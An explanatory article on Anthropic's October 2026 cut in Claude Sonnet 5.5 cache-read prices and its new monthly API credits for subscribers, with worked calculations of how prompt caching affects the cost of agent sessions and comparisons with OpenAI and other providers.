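# Anthropic's October 2026 cut in Claude Sonnet 5.5 cache-read prices and its monthly API credits for subscribers

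## What Anthropic announced, and how Claude is paid for

On 7 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released a small model called Claude Haiku 5.5 and made two changes to its other products. It halved the price of cache reads (the charge for reusing text that a model has already processed) on its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens. It also gave subscribers to its Max and Team plans a monthly API credit to spend on its developer platform, worth $100 or $200 on the individual Max plans and up to $500 on Team. Anthropic estimates in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) that the cheaper cache reads cut the cost of most agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many successive calls, by around 20%. Some outlets date the news to 8 October, including Levytam in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Adds Monthly API Credits*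 (2026) and 字母榜 in the Chinese article *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026), but both articles appeared while it was still 7 October in the United States. Anthropic's *Release notes* also list the model and the credit under 7 October, though the company took a few days to roll the credit out.

Haiku 5.5 was the third new Claude model in about two weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reports that it came out fifteen days after the larger Opus 5.5 and nine days after Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic had therefore charged Sonnet 5.5's original cache-read price for little more than a week before halving it.

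Developers pay Anthropic for each token their software sends or receives, while subscribers pay a flat fee for use up to a limit. The cache-read price is one of the per-token prices, and the monthly credit gives subscribers some money to spend on per-token use.

### Tokens, input and output

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the average English token as roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a long research paper is perhaps 125,000. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

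The rule is only rough because models split text into tokens differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the same text counts as about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic cut the price per token by 90% for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but because of the higher token count, the price of processing a page of text fell by about 87%. For longer prompts, the price fell by 50% per token but only about 35% per page. The higher token count is part of the reason the company puts the average saving at 75% and not 90%, as Riley (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*. Comparing two models by their price per token therefore requires checking how many tokens each one counts for the same text.

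Anthropic charges separately for input and output. Input, or the prompt, is everything the developer's software sends, including standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, documents, the conversation so far and the latest question. Output is what the model writes back. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the same one-to-five ratio holds across the whole Claude price list. A technical reason for output to cost more is that a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each.

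Input can still be the larger part of a bill, because there is usually so much more of it. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to resend the whole conversation with each new message. An agent may make dozens or hundreds of calls on one task (together they make up a session), and each call includes the session's opening instructions and every file the agent has read so far. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that without caching, the model behind the company's coding agent would have to process the full history again on every turn.

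### How prompt caching works

Prompt caching avoids most of that repeated work. When a model of this kind processes a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To handle a later token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, uses the comparison to weight each earlier token, and mixes their values in those proportions. This carries information from earlier in the text to later words.

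A token's key and value depend only on that token and the tokens before it. So if two prompts open with the same 50,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same in both, and a provider that kept them from the first call can load them for the second and start computing at token 50,001. But if the hundredth token changes, the provider has to recompute everything after it, even where the wording is identical, because each later token now follows a different text.

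The procedure in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company's guide for developers, runs like this:

1. The developer marks the point up to which the prompt should be stored. Anthropic calls the mark a breakpoint and allows up to four. With automatic caching the system places the mark itself, at the end of the latest message, and moves it along as the conversation grows.
2. When a call arrives, the system computes a fingerprint of the whole prompt up to the breakpoint and looks for a stored entry with the same fingerprint.
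3. If it finds none, it steps back through the prompt block by block (a block is a unit such as a message or a tool description) and checks for an entry that an earlier call left at one of those positions. It checks at most 20 positions, the breakpoint included.
4. On a match, it loads the stored keys and values and processes only what follows. If nothing matches, it processes the whole prompt.
5. It stores the newly processed part, up to the breakpoint, once the reply has started.

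Caching works very well for an agent that only adds to the end of its history. The second call reads the first call's prompt from the cache and adds the new material to it, mostly the model's last reply and whatever its tools returned. Each piece of the history is written to the cache once, and every later call in the session reads it.

The match has to be exact. A prompt always starts with tool descriptions, followed by standing instructions and then messages, and a change to one part invalidates the cache for that part and everything after it. Editing one tool description therefore invalidates the whole cache. Switching on web search changes the standing instructions, so only the tool descriptions stay cached, while adding an image affects only the messages. Some faults are harder to spot. If the software puts the current time just ahead of the breakpoint, no later call can match the stored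 entry, so the developer pays to write to the cache on every call and never reads from it. Some programming languages shuffle the order of fields when they convert data to text, which has the same effect. An entry also becomes available only once the first reply has begun, so ten identical calls sent at the same moment will all miss.

Caching does not change the model's responses. Anthropic keeps each organisation's cache separate, so one customer cannot benefit from another's even when their prompts are identical.

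A cache read costs the provider less than fresh processing because it skips taking every token of the prompt through every layer of the network, which accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic in handling a long prompt. The remaining costs come mostly from memory. The keys and values of a long prompt take up a lot of space for as long as the cache entry lasts, whether or not another call uses them. Each read also has to move them through the processors again, because the new tokens must be compared with all of the stored keys. Anthropic's pricing is consistent with this, with a charge for storing a prompt and a low but nonzero charge for reusing it. It is hard to judge from outside how closely the prices follow the company's real costs.

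### The bill for a call

Anthropic sets its cache prices as multiples of the base input price, which it charges for prompt tokens that are neither written to the cache nor read from it. Storing tokens for five minutes costs 1.25 times the base price, and storing them for an hour costs twice the base price. Reading them normally costs a tenth of the base price. Opus 5.5 already had a rate of a twentieth, and Sonnet 5.5 has had the same rate since 7 October. On the Fable and Mythos lines, Anthropic's most expensive models, a read costs a fortieth.

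Each read renews a cache entry at no extra charge, so an agent that makes a call every minute or two can keep a five-minute entry alive all day and never pay to write the same tokens twice. The five minutes start when a call begins, so a reply that takes four minutes to generate leaves only about one minute for the next call to start. The minimum length for caching on Sonnet 5.5 is 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. The system processes anything shorter without caching it and returns no error, so a developer may not notice.

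With these rules the token bill for any call, or for a whole session, is a sum of four terms:

**Bill = (F × f) + (W × w) + (R × r) + (O × o)**

The capital letters are token counts in millions: F is fresh input, W is cache writes, R is cache reads and O is output. The lowercase letters are the matching prices per million tokens. If a session uses both cache lifetimes, the second term splits in two, one for each write price. Anthropic returns all of the counts with every reply, under names that mislead some people. The "input tokens" figure is only F, the part of the prompt after the last breakpoint, which can be tiny on a well-cached call.

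In one of the guide's examples, a developer has cached a 200,000-token document and sends a 50-token question. Suppose the model is Sonnet 5.5, each answer is 500 tokens long, and the developer asks three separate questions, sending the document with each. Each question costs a hundredth of a cent and each answer half a cent. The rest of the cost is the document, which costs 40 cents as fresh input, 50 cents as a five-minute cache write, 80 cents as a one-hour cache write, and 2 cents as a cache read. The running totals are as follows.

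| | After 1 question | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.41 | $0.81 | $1.22 |
| Five-minute cache, questions close together | $0.51 | $0.53 | $0.56 |
| Five-minute cache, more than five minutes between questions | $0.51 | $1.01 | $1.52 |
| One-hour cache, all within the hour | $0.81 | $0.83 | $0.86 |

The five-minute cache saves money from the first read, and the one-hour cache from the second. A lower read price does not change this, because even if reads were free, a one-hour write at twice the base price plus one read would cost the same as two uncached calls. In the third row, the questions come so slowly that the entry expires every time, and caching costs more than not caching.

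The formula leaves out a few discounts and extra charges. Customers can submit work that can wait in batches at half price. Those who require processing inside the United States pay 10% more on every term of the formula. Web searches cost $10 per thousand. Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent on its own machines, adds $0.08 per hour the agent is active.

The saving from cheaper cache reads depends on how large R is relative to the other three counts, and it can be small. Anthropic's price list gives the cost of an hour of coding on an older model, Opus 5, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The hour costs $0.705 without caching and $0.525 if 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads. Output accounts for $0.375 of the lower figure and cache reads for $0.02, so halving the read price would save one cent. The example includes no charge for cache writes,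 which would have added a little over a cent if the other 10,000 input tokens had all been writes. A 20% saving would require far more cache reads per output token.

### Paying by the token or by the month

All of these prices apply on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. A developer opens an account on its website, the Claude Console, buys credits and creates an API key, a password that lets software call Claude through the application programming interface (API). Each call is charged against the credit balance using the formula, and a developer whose software makes no calls in a month owes nothing for tokens. Large customers can arrange to pay by invoice.

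Most people who use Claude directly never get such a bill. They use it on the web, on a phone or in a desktop program, either free or on a paid plan. Pro is the entry-level paid plan for individuals. At the time of the announcement, the plans above it were Max 5x at $100 a month and Max 20x at $200, which Anthropic renamed Max and Ultra later in October. Companies can buy Team or Enterprise plans. The fee for an individual plan covers use up to the plan limits. For most paid plans, Anthropic describes a session limit, which resets every five hours, and a weekly limit. ("Session" here means a stretch of time, not the calls an agent makes on one task, as it does elsewhere.) The top plans also have a separate weekly limit on the use of Fable.

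Subscribers who reach a limit can wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, which pay for further use of the Claude apps at the rates developers pay. Until they use credits, their charges don't depend on how many tokens they use or how many of those come from a cache. The price of a cache read therefore affects developers' bills, but it affects subscribers' bills only when they use credits.

The two systems overlap most in programs that accept either kind of payment, such as the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, a user who signs in with a Claude plan draws on the plan's limits, while one who supplies an API key draws on a Console account. The same work on the same model can therefore be free of extra charge under a plan but billed per token with an API key.

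Until October 2026, customers paid for Claude subscriptions and API use entirely separately. In the spring of that year, Anthropic explained in *I have a paid Claude subscription (Pro, Max, Team, or Enterprise plans)*, a help page for customers who wondered why they had to pay twice, that the plans and the Console were separate products and that a subscription did not include API access. Someone paying $200 a month for the largest individual plan still had to open a Console account to use Claude in their own program, and had to buy credits there after using up a small free allowance for new developers. They could not use what was left of that month's plan allowance for API calls.

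The monthly API credit was the first ongoing link between the two accounts. Subscribers who connect a Console account to their plan can spend the credit on API calls, but not on extra use of the Claude apps.

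## How cache reads became a large part of the bill, 2024 to September 2026

Anthropic introduced prompt caching on the Claude API in August 2024, as a public beta for three models, and made it generally available that December. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), writing tokens to the cache originally cost 25% more than the base input price, and reading them cost 10% of the base price. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the company's most intelligent model, fresh input cost $3 per million tokens, cache writes cost $3.75 and cache reads cost $0.30. Cache reads on the small Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.03 per million tokens, slightly more than 10% of its $0.25 input price, presumably because Anthropic rounded up from $0.025.

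Anthropic presented caching mainly as a way to send a long text once and refer to it many times. Agents that search and use tools were one of six uses it listed, along with others such as answering questions about a book. In its own test with a 100,000-token book, caching cut the cost by 90% and the wait for the first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4. It saved only 53% on a ten-turn conversation with a long system prompt, in part because caching doesn't reduce the price of the model's replies. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) compared the feature to one that Google offered for its Gemini models in *Prompt caching with Claude*, a blog post of 14 August.

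Developers who cached a book or a manual paid a discounted input price each time the model read it from the cache. The text stayed the same length, so twice as many questions meant about twice as many tokens read. An agent's cached text grows as it works, so twice as many requests mean more than twice as many tokens read.

### Why reads pile up in agent sessions

An agent's history grows with every call, and the next call reads all of it again. Suppose a session opens with S tokens of instructions and files, each call adds d tokens (the model's output plus whatever its tools return), and every call finds the earlier history in the cache. The second call reads S tokens, the third reads S + d, the fourth S + 2d, and so on. Over n calls the total is:

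**Cache reads = (n − 1) × S + d × (n − 1) × (n − 2) / 2**

Cache reads grow roughly with the square of the number of calls, while output and cache writes grow only in proportion to it.

Alderson works through a hypothetical session of this kind in *Watch out for cache read costs*. It starts at 60,000 tokens, and each call adds 500 tokens of output and 5,000 tokens of tool results, as when an agent runs a short search command and gets back long extracts. At the prices of Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, the session costs the following:

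| | 20 calls | 100 calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $1.04 | $16.31 | 15.7 times |
| Cache writes | $1.03 | $3.78 | 3.7 times |
| Output | $0.25 | $1.25 | 5 times |
| Total | $2.32 | $21.34 | 9.2 times |

Cache reads account for 45% of the bill after 20 calls and 76% after 100. By then the agent has read 32.6 million tokens from the cache, although its history is only about 600,000 tokens long. Reads increase by less than the 25 times expected if they grew with the square of the number of calls, because the opening 60,000 tokens add the same amount to every call. Alderson also points out that 10% fewer calls cuts the cost of a long run by around 16%, which favours specialised tools that get more done in each call.

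These are modelled numbers. Alderson assumes that every call hits the cache, and the ratio of ten tokens returned by tools to one written by the model suits searching documents or code better than writing long programs. The growth is also limited because Opus 5 accepts at most 1 million tokens in a prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes compacts a long conversation or clears old tool results. Later calls then read less, but the software has to rebuild part of the cache.

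*Manage costs effectively*, Anthropic's cost guide for Claude Code, gives the token counts for an example session on an older model, Sonnet 4.6. The session read 940,000 tokens from the cache and wrote 50,000 to it, with 1,200 tokens of fresh input and 5,300 of output. Cache reads made up 94% of the tokens but, at $0.30 per million, about half of the 55-cent cost, because the other kinds of token were far more expensive. An output token, for example, cost as much as 50 tokens read from the cache.

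The guide also has a sample of Claude Code's cache statistics, in which 91% of the input tokens over 14 calls came from the cache. Two of the calls missed the cache, and the software wrote 310,200 tokens to it again. At Sonnet 5.5's launch prices, writing that many tokens to the one-hour cache costs $1.24, while reading them costs 6 cents. A session can therefore get nearly all its input from the cache while a few misses still account for a good part of its cost. Both samples are illustrations in a manual, not averages across users. The guide does give an average for companies' total spending, around $13 per developer per active day, but doesn't list cache reads separately.

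When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said more broadly that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work, according to Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). On a later product page, also titled *Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic more cautiously calls reads "a large share of the cost of long-running agentic work". Session length could account for much of the difference, since reads in Alderson's example first exceed half of the bill at the 26th call.

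### The price cuts of September 2026

Alderson also argues that a tenth of the input price was far more than a read cost to provide. At two minutes a call, the 100-call session lasts about 3.3 hours, with an average of 330,000 tokens in the cache. Anthropic doesn't publish how much data it stores per token, but at a guess of 30 kilobytes, the cache takes up around 10 gigabytes. The $16.31 for cache reads is then about 50 cents per gigabyte per hour, while Amazon's cloud business rents out memory for well under one cent. Alderson concedes that the comparison leaves out other costs, especially the networking needed to get the stored data to the right processors in time. But the 50-cent estimate could be several times too high and still leave a wide margin, and Alderson expected the market to push the price down.

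Anthropic first cut cache-read prices on its most expensive models. Fable 5 had followed the old rule, with reads at $1 and input at $10, according to a price table in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. With Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, Anthropic cut reads to $0.25 and kept input and output prices the same. Its rate card also lists reads at $0.25 for Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability. Reads on Fable 5.1 now cost a fortieth of the base input price. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes developers' calls to many AI providers, noted that reads on every other Claude model still cost a tenth. It also warned that without the new rate on file, its software would use the full input price and overstate the cost of reads 40 times.

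Cheaper cache reads didn't always lower the total cost of a task. *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026) compared the two models over 57 paid runs for Firecrawl, which sells web-data tools for agents. Fable 5.1 used more output tokens at every effort level (a setting for how much the model reasons), from 12% more at high effort to 37% more at low. Bray also cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that the cost per task on its own tests rose 18%, from $3.14 to $3.69. Output on Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million tokens, 200 times as much as a cache read, so a modest amount of extra reasoning can cancel out the saving unless a session involves a lot of cache reads.

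Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic cut three prices by 20%, lowering input from $5 to $4, output from $25 to $20 and five-minute cache writes from $6.25 to $5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Cache reads fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20, a twentieth of the new input price.

For someone moving from Opus 5 with the same token counts, the saving therefore depended on how much of the old bill had gone on reads:

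**Saving = 20% + 40% × (share of the old bill spent on cache reads)**

A developer who never used the cache saved 20%, and one whose bill was almost all cache reads saved close to 60%. suwa_nobu's test on the Japanese programmers' site Qiita, *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, found savings of between 24% and 59% depending on how the calls hit the cache, which is nearly the whole range of the formula.

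The formula also limits how broadly Anthropic's statement about the majority of the cost can apply. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, which Vonk explains reflects both lower prices and fewer tokens. If reads had made up more than half of the old bill, the price cuts alone would have saved more than 40%. So reads were probably less than half of the cost across the typical workloads behind Anthropic's estimate. The statement can still be true of agentic and coding work, which is only part of customers' use. Vonk adds that Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so developers who had switched reasoning off on Opus 5 for quick, simple calls can't count on the average saving.

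Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September at the same prices as Sonnet 5, including $0.20 for cache reads (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026). Anthropic expected the new model to cost up to 30% less per task, but only because it needed fewer tokens. At the end of September, cache-read prices were as follows.

| Model | Released | Base input, per million tokens | Cache read, per million tokens | Read price as share of input |
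|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | $3.00 | $0.30 | 10% |
| Fable 5 | Before September 2026 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 10% |
| Opus 5 | Before September 2026 | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Sonnet 5 | Before September 2026 | $2.00 | $0.20 | 10% |
| Fable 5.1 | Around 1 September 2026 | $10.00 | $0.25 | 2.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | $2.00 | $0.20 | 10% |

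The last two rows show that Sonnet 5.5 cost half as much as Opus 5.5 for input, output and cache writes, but cache reads cost $0.20 on both. For the nine days until the October cut, the longer an agent worked, the smaller the percentage a developer saved by choosing Sonnet. Applying each model's list prices to the token counts from Alderson's session shows the size of the effect.

| Model | 20 calls | 100 calls | Cache reads as share of the 100-call bill |
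|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $4.64 | $42.68 | 76% |
| Fable 5.1 | $3.08 | $18.21 | 45% |
| Opus 5 | $2.32 | $21.34 | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 | $1.44 | $10.55 | 62% |
| Sonnet 5.5 at launch | $0.93 | $8.54 | 76% |

Sonnet 5.5 was 36% cheaper than Opus 5.5 for the short session but only 19% cheaper for the long one. If Opus 5.5 had finished the long session's work with a fifth fewer calls, it would have cost less than Sonnet. Earlier in the month, between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the 100-call session was about $3 cheaper on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, even though Fable's input and output prices were twice as high. Real sessions would differ from these totals because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

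### What rivals charged for cached input

OpenAI also charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads for most of 2026. When it announced GPT-5.6, in a passage that Willison quotes, it priced cache writes at 1.25 times the input price and kept the 90% discount on reads, with a cache life of at least 30 minutes. OpenAI kept the same discount when it lowered its input prices that summer. Cached input fell from $0.50 to $0.40 on GPT-5.6 Sol and from $0.10 to $0.02 on the small GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum.

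On the day Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* that OpenAI credited the lower prices to improvements in caching and in how it runs its models. OpenAI's price list of 27 September listed cached input on GPT-6 Sol at $0.20 and cache writes at $2.50. Sonnet 5.5 launched the next day with the same four prices.

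GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, had the same input and output prices as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but its cached input cost $1 per million tokens, four times as much. OpenAI was cheaper among small models, with cached input at $0.01 on GPT-6 Luna against $0.10 on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. The Chinese company DeepSeek charged even less. Alderson's 100-call session cost 19 cents on its V4-Flash model, which implies a cache-read price of about a third of a cent per million tokens, though Alderson mentioned rumours that DeepSeek would raise it.

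OpenAI then stopped charging one-tenth of the input price for cache reads on its mid-priced model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists cached input at $0.10 per million tokens, 95% below the input price and half GPT-6 Sol's cached-input price. The company did not change the input, output or cache-write prices. GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale by 7 October. In the days before Anthropic's cut, its main price list differed from Sonnet 5.5's only in the cache-read price, the price that matters most in long agent sessions.

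However, the $0.10 price applied only to shorter prompts. For long prompts, OpenAI doubles its prices for input, cached input and cache writes, and charges 1.5 times as much for output. 字母榜 gives the threshold as 272,000 tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and Alderson gives the same figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonnet 5.5 has no such surcharge. If GPT-6.1 Sol has the same threshold, Alderson's 20-call session would cost $0.72 on it and $0.93 on Sonnet 5.5 at launch prices. The 100-call session would cost slightly more on GPT-6.1 Sol, $8.91 against $8.54, because every call from the 40th onward is over the threshold.

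## The cut of 7 October and what it saves

Anthropic cut the price of Sonnet 5.5 cache reads from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens, the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol's. It changed no other price for the model. Input, output and both kinds of cache write cost the same on Anthropic's current price list as they did on its reference page for the model before the cut.

| Per million tokens | Sonnet 5.5 before 7 October | Sonnet 5.5 since | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | Haiku 5.5, longer prompts |
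|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Five-minute cache write | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $0.125 | $0.625 |
| One-hour cache write | $4.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Output | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Sonnet 5.5 still has no surcharge for long prompts, so it is now clearly cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol in long sessions. Alderson's 100-call session costs $5.27 at the new price, compared with an estimated $8.91 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

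Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider, and they get the cut automatically only where Anthropic sets the price. It does so for Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, where it calculates each customer's usage in dollars at its own standard rates, applies any negotiated discount, and converts the total into billing units worth one cent each. Customers there may not notice the cut, because the cloud bill has a single line for all Claude usage and the lower price only reduces the number of units. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own price lists, so the cut doesn't automatically apply to them.

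The batch discount and the surcharge for processing in the United States apply to the whole token bill, so they don't change the percentage a developer saves from the cut.

### The 20% estimate

Only one of the four terms in the token bill changed, so the saving depends on a single number:

**Saving = ½ × (share of the old bill spent on cache reads)**

The saving is always less than 50%, because an agent must also write its history to the cache and produce some output. Anthropic's estimate of around 20% on most agentic work implies that cache reads made up about 40% of the bill before the cut.

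Cache reads are so cheap that a session needs many of them to reach that share. To save 20%, it has to read about 33 tokens from the cache for every token of output, plus about 8 for every token it writes to the cache and 7 for every token of fresh input. An agent that makes dozens of calls can easily do this, but a chatbot that gives long answers to short prompts can't.

The cut saves very different amounts in two examples from Anthropic's documentation. The sample Claude Code session in the cost guide would have cost 37 cents on Sonnet 5.5 at launch and would cost 27 cents now, a saving of just over 25%. The saving on the hour of coding in the price list would be about 2%. That example has fewer than three tokens read for each token of output, which is unusual for an agent that rereads its history on every call. The cost guide's session is a better test of a claim about agentic work, and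 20% is a slightly cautious estimate of its saving.

Anthropic said in September that reads make up most of the cost of agentic work, Vonk reported. That implied a larger saving. Sonnet 5.5's launch prices were all exactly 40% of Opus 5's, so reads would have made up the same share of a session's cost on both models. If that share was more than half, halving the read price should cut the session's cost by more than 25%. Anthropic may have been thinking of longer sessions in September, or developers may give Sonnet shorter jobs than Opus.

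A 40% share fits better with the saving Anthropic advertised for Opus 5.5. At that share, September's price cuts would have taken 36% off an Opus 5 bill, and a fall of only about 6% in token use would account for the rest.

### A worked session

The session below is an example with assumed sizes. An agent on Sonnet 5.5 starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files. It makes 40 calls, close enough together that the five-minute cache never expires. On each call the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,000, and both become part of the history for the next call.

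| | Tokens | Cost before the cut | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 1,891,500 | $0.378 | $0.189 |
| Cache writes | 78,500 | $0.196 | $0.196 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.200 | $0.200 |
| Total | 1,990,000 | $0.775 | $0.585 |

The developer saves 19 cents, or 24%. The percentage is higher in longer sessions, because reads grow faster than the other costs.

| Calls | Cost before | Cost after | Reads as share of old bill | Saving |
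|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.18 | $0.16 | 26% | 13% |
| 25 | $0.44 | $0.35 | 40% | 20% |
| 40 | $0.77 | $0.59 | 49% | 24% |
| 100 | $2.77 | $1.85 | 67% | 33% |

With these sizes, Anthropic's estimate is right for a session of 25 calls. In the 40-call session, the saving would fall to 17% if the model wrote 2,000 tokens on each call, as it might when drafting code, because output would take up more of the bill. It would fall to 21% if the session used the one-hour cache throughout, because cache writes would cost more. If the tools instead returned 5,000 tokens each time, the saving would be 28%. Most plausible agent sessions with at least a few dozen calls save between 15% and 35%, so "around 20%" is about right for the shorter ones and too low for the longest.

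A developer who doesn't use caching saves nothing from the cut. Without caching, the agent would send 1.97 million tokens of fresh input over the 40 calls, and the session would cost $4.14 both before and after 7 October. Caching saves $3.37 of that at the old read price, about 18 times the further 19 cents saved by the cut.

Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month. If a company spent all of that on Sonnet 5.5, a 20% saving would be $30 to $50 per developer a month. A company that also uses Opus would save 20% only on the Sonnet part of its spending.

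### Lost cache entries and long histories

When a cache entry expires, or a change near the start of the prompt invalidates it, the developer pays the write price instead of the read price for the affected tokens. On Sonnet 5.5, a five-minute write used to cost 12.5 times as much as a read and now costs 25 times as much. For one-hour writes, the ratio rose from 20 to 40.

If the developer in the 40-call session takes a ten-minute break just before the last call, the system has to write 77,000 tokens to the cache again. This adds 18.5 cents to the bill, almost as much as the price cut saved over the entire session. Before the cut, the break would have added 17.7 cents, so the extra cost is only slightly larger in dollars, but it has risen from 23% to 32% of the session's normal cost. Developers therefore need to watch for cache misses to get the full benefit of the cut.

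One protection is the one-hour cache, which would add 12 cents to the session. The late break costs more than that, so the one-hour cache pays off if the developer expects even one. It may not pay off for an early break, when there is less history to write to the cache again. A break after the first call, for example, would add only about 5 cents, because the agent would have to write only the opening 20,000 tokens again.

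Another option is to keep a five-minute entry alive by sending a very short call every few minutes, since each read renews the entry at no extra charge. With 77,000 tokens in the cache, each call now costs a little under 0.8 cents, half as much as before. The developer can do this for almost two hours before the calls cost more than letting the entry expire and writing it again. At the old price, the limit was a little under an hour.

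Cheaper reads also weaken the financial case for removing old material from an agent's history. Suppose the history contains 20,000 tokens of old search results, followed by 20,000 tokens of later work. Deleting the results saves the cost of reading them on every later call. But it also changes the text before the later work, so the system has to write that work to the cache again. At the old price, the deletion paid for itself after about 12 more calls. Now it takes 24. Deleting old results may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as making room in the prompt or helping the model focus on what matters.

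### Choosing between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5

Every token price on Sonnet 5.5 is now exactly half the Opus 5.5 price, so a session with the same token counts costs half as much on Sonnet, whatever its length. The 40-call session costs $1.17 on Opus 5.5. Before the cut, it cost 66% as much on Sonnet, and the percentage was higher for longer sessions.

However, the two models won't usually need the same number of tokens. If Sonnet took more calls than Opus, the extra calls would add to the cost, and each would reread a longer history. In the worked session, where Opus finishes in 40 calls, Sonnet used to be cheaper if it needed no more than 54 calls, and is now cheaper up to 71. That is less than twice as many calls as Opus, even though the price is half, because the history being reread grows with each call.

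Comparing the two models at their default settings may also be unfair. The default effort level is high on Sonnet 5.5 and medium on Opus 5.5, and developers pay for reasoning as output. A fair test would run both models on the same jobs at several effort levels and compare the total bills and how often each model got the job right.

The difference in quality may be small for many jobs. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5 scores only two points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work in a range of occupations. The company recommends Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and producing documents and spreadsheets, and Opus for complex work that needs careful judgement. The price cut strengthens the case for Sonnet most in long jobs that suit it, such as working through a list of known bugs, where the old read price had removed much of its cost advantage.

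### How many tokens Sonnet 5.5 uses

At launch, Anthropic said Sonnet 5.5 cost up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5 because it used fewer tokens. The October cut adds to that saving, since Sonnet 5's cache-read price is still $0.20. If a task saved the full 30% and cheaper reads then cut the remaining cost by 20%, it would cost 44% less than on Sonnet 5. However, 30% is the best case, and many tasks will save less.

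Cost per task can also understate an improvement, because it includes tasks the model fails. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step command-line work, while Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. If an attempt cost the same on both models, Sonnet 5 would cost almost seven times as much per task completed. On routine work that both models can do, the difference would be much smaller.

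Extra output can cancel out what the cut saves. In the 40-call session, Sonnet 5.5 writes 500 tokens per call. If it wrote about 830, the session would cost as much as it did before 7 October. Most of the added cost comes from the output price of the extra 330 tokens per call, and the rest comes from writing them to the cache and reading them again on later calls. Fable 5.1 had the same problem in September.

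The effort setting can make a much larger difference than any recent price change. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he gives to every new model. At low effort, the drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort, it took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much. The drawing is a single call with a short prompt, so caching hardly affects its cost, and the difference for an agent would depend on the work. But a developer who runs Sonnet 5.5 on high effort for simple jobs could well save more by lowering the setting than from any change in the cache-read price.

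Developers still on Sonnet 5 have to switch models to get the lower price, and Anthropic lists five changes in Sonnet 5.5 that can break existing code. For example, a request that forces the model to use a tool now returns an error. Reasoning is also on by default, although developers can turn off the part that comes before the model starts work.

### When Haiku 5.5 is the cheaper choice

For the same token counts, Haiku 5.5 is cheaper than Sonnet 5.5 at every prompt length. Both models use the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Anthropic introduced with Claude 4.7, so the same text has the same token count on each. The 40-call session would cost just under 4 cents on Haiku 5.5, about a fifteenth of the 59 cents on Sonnet 5.5.

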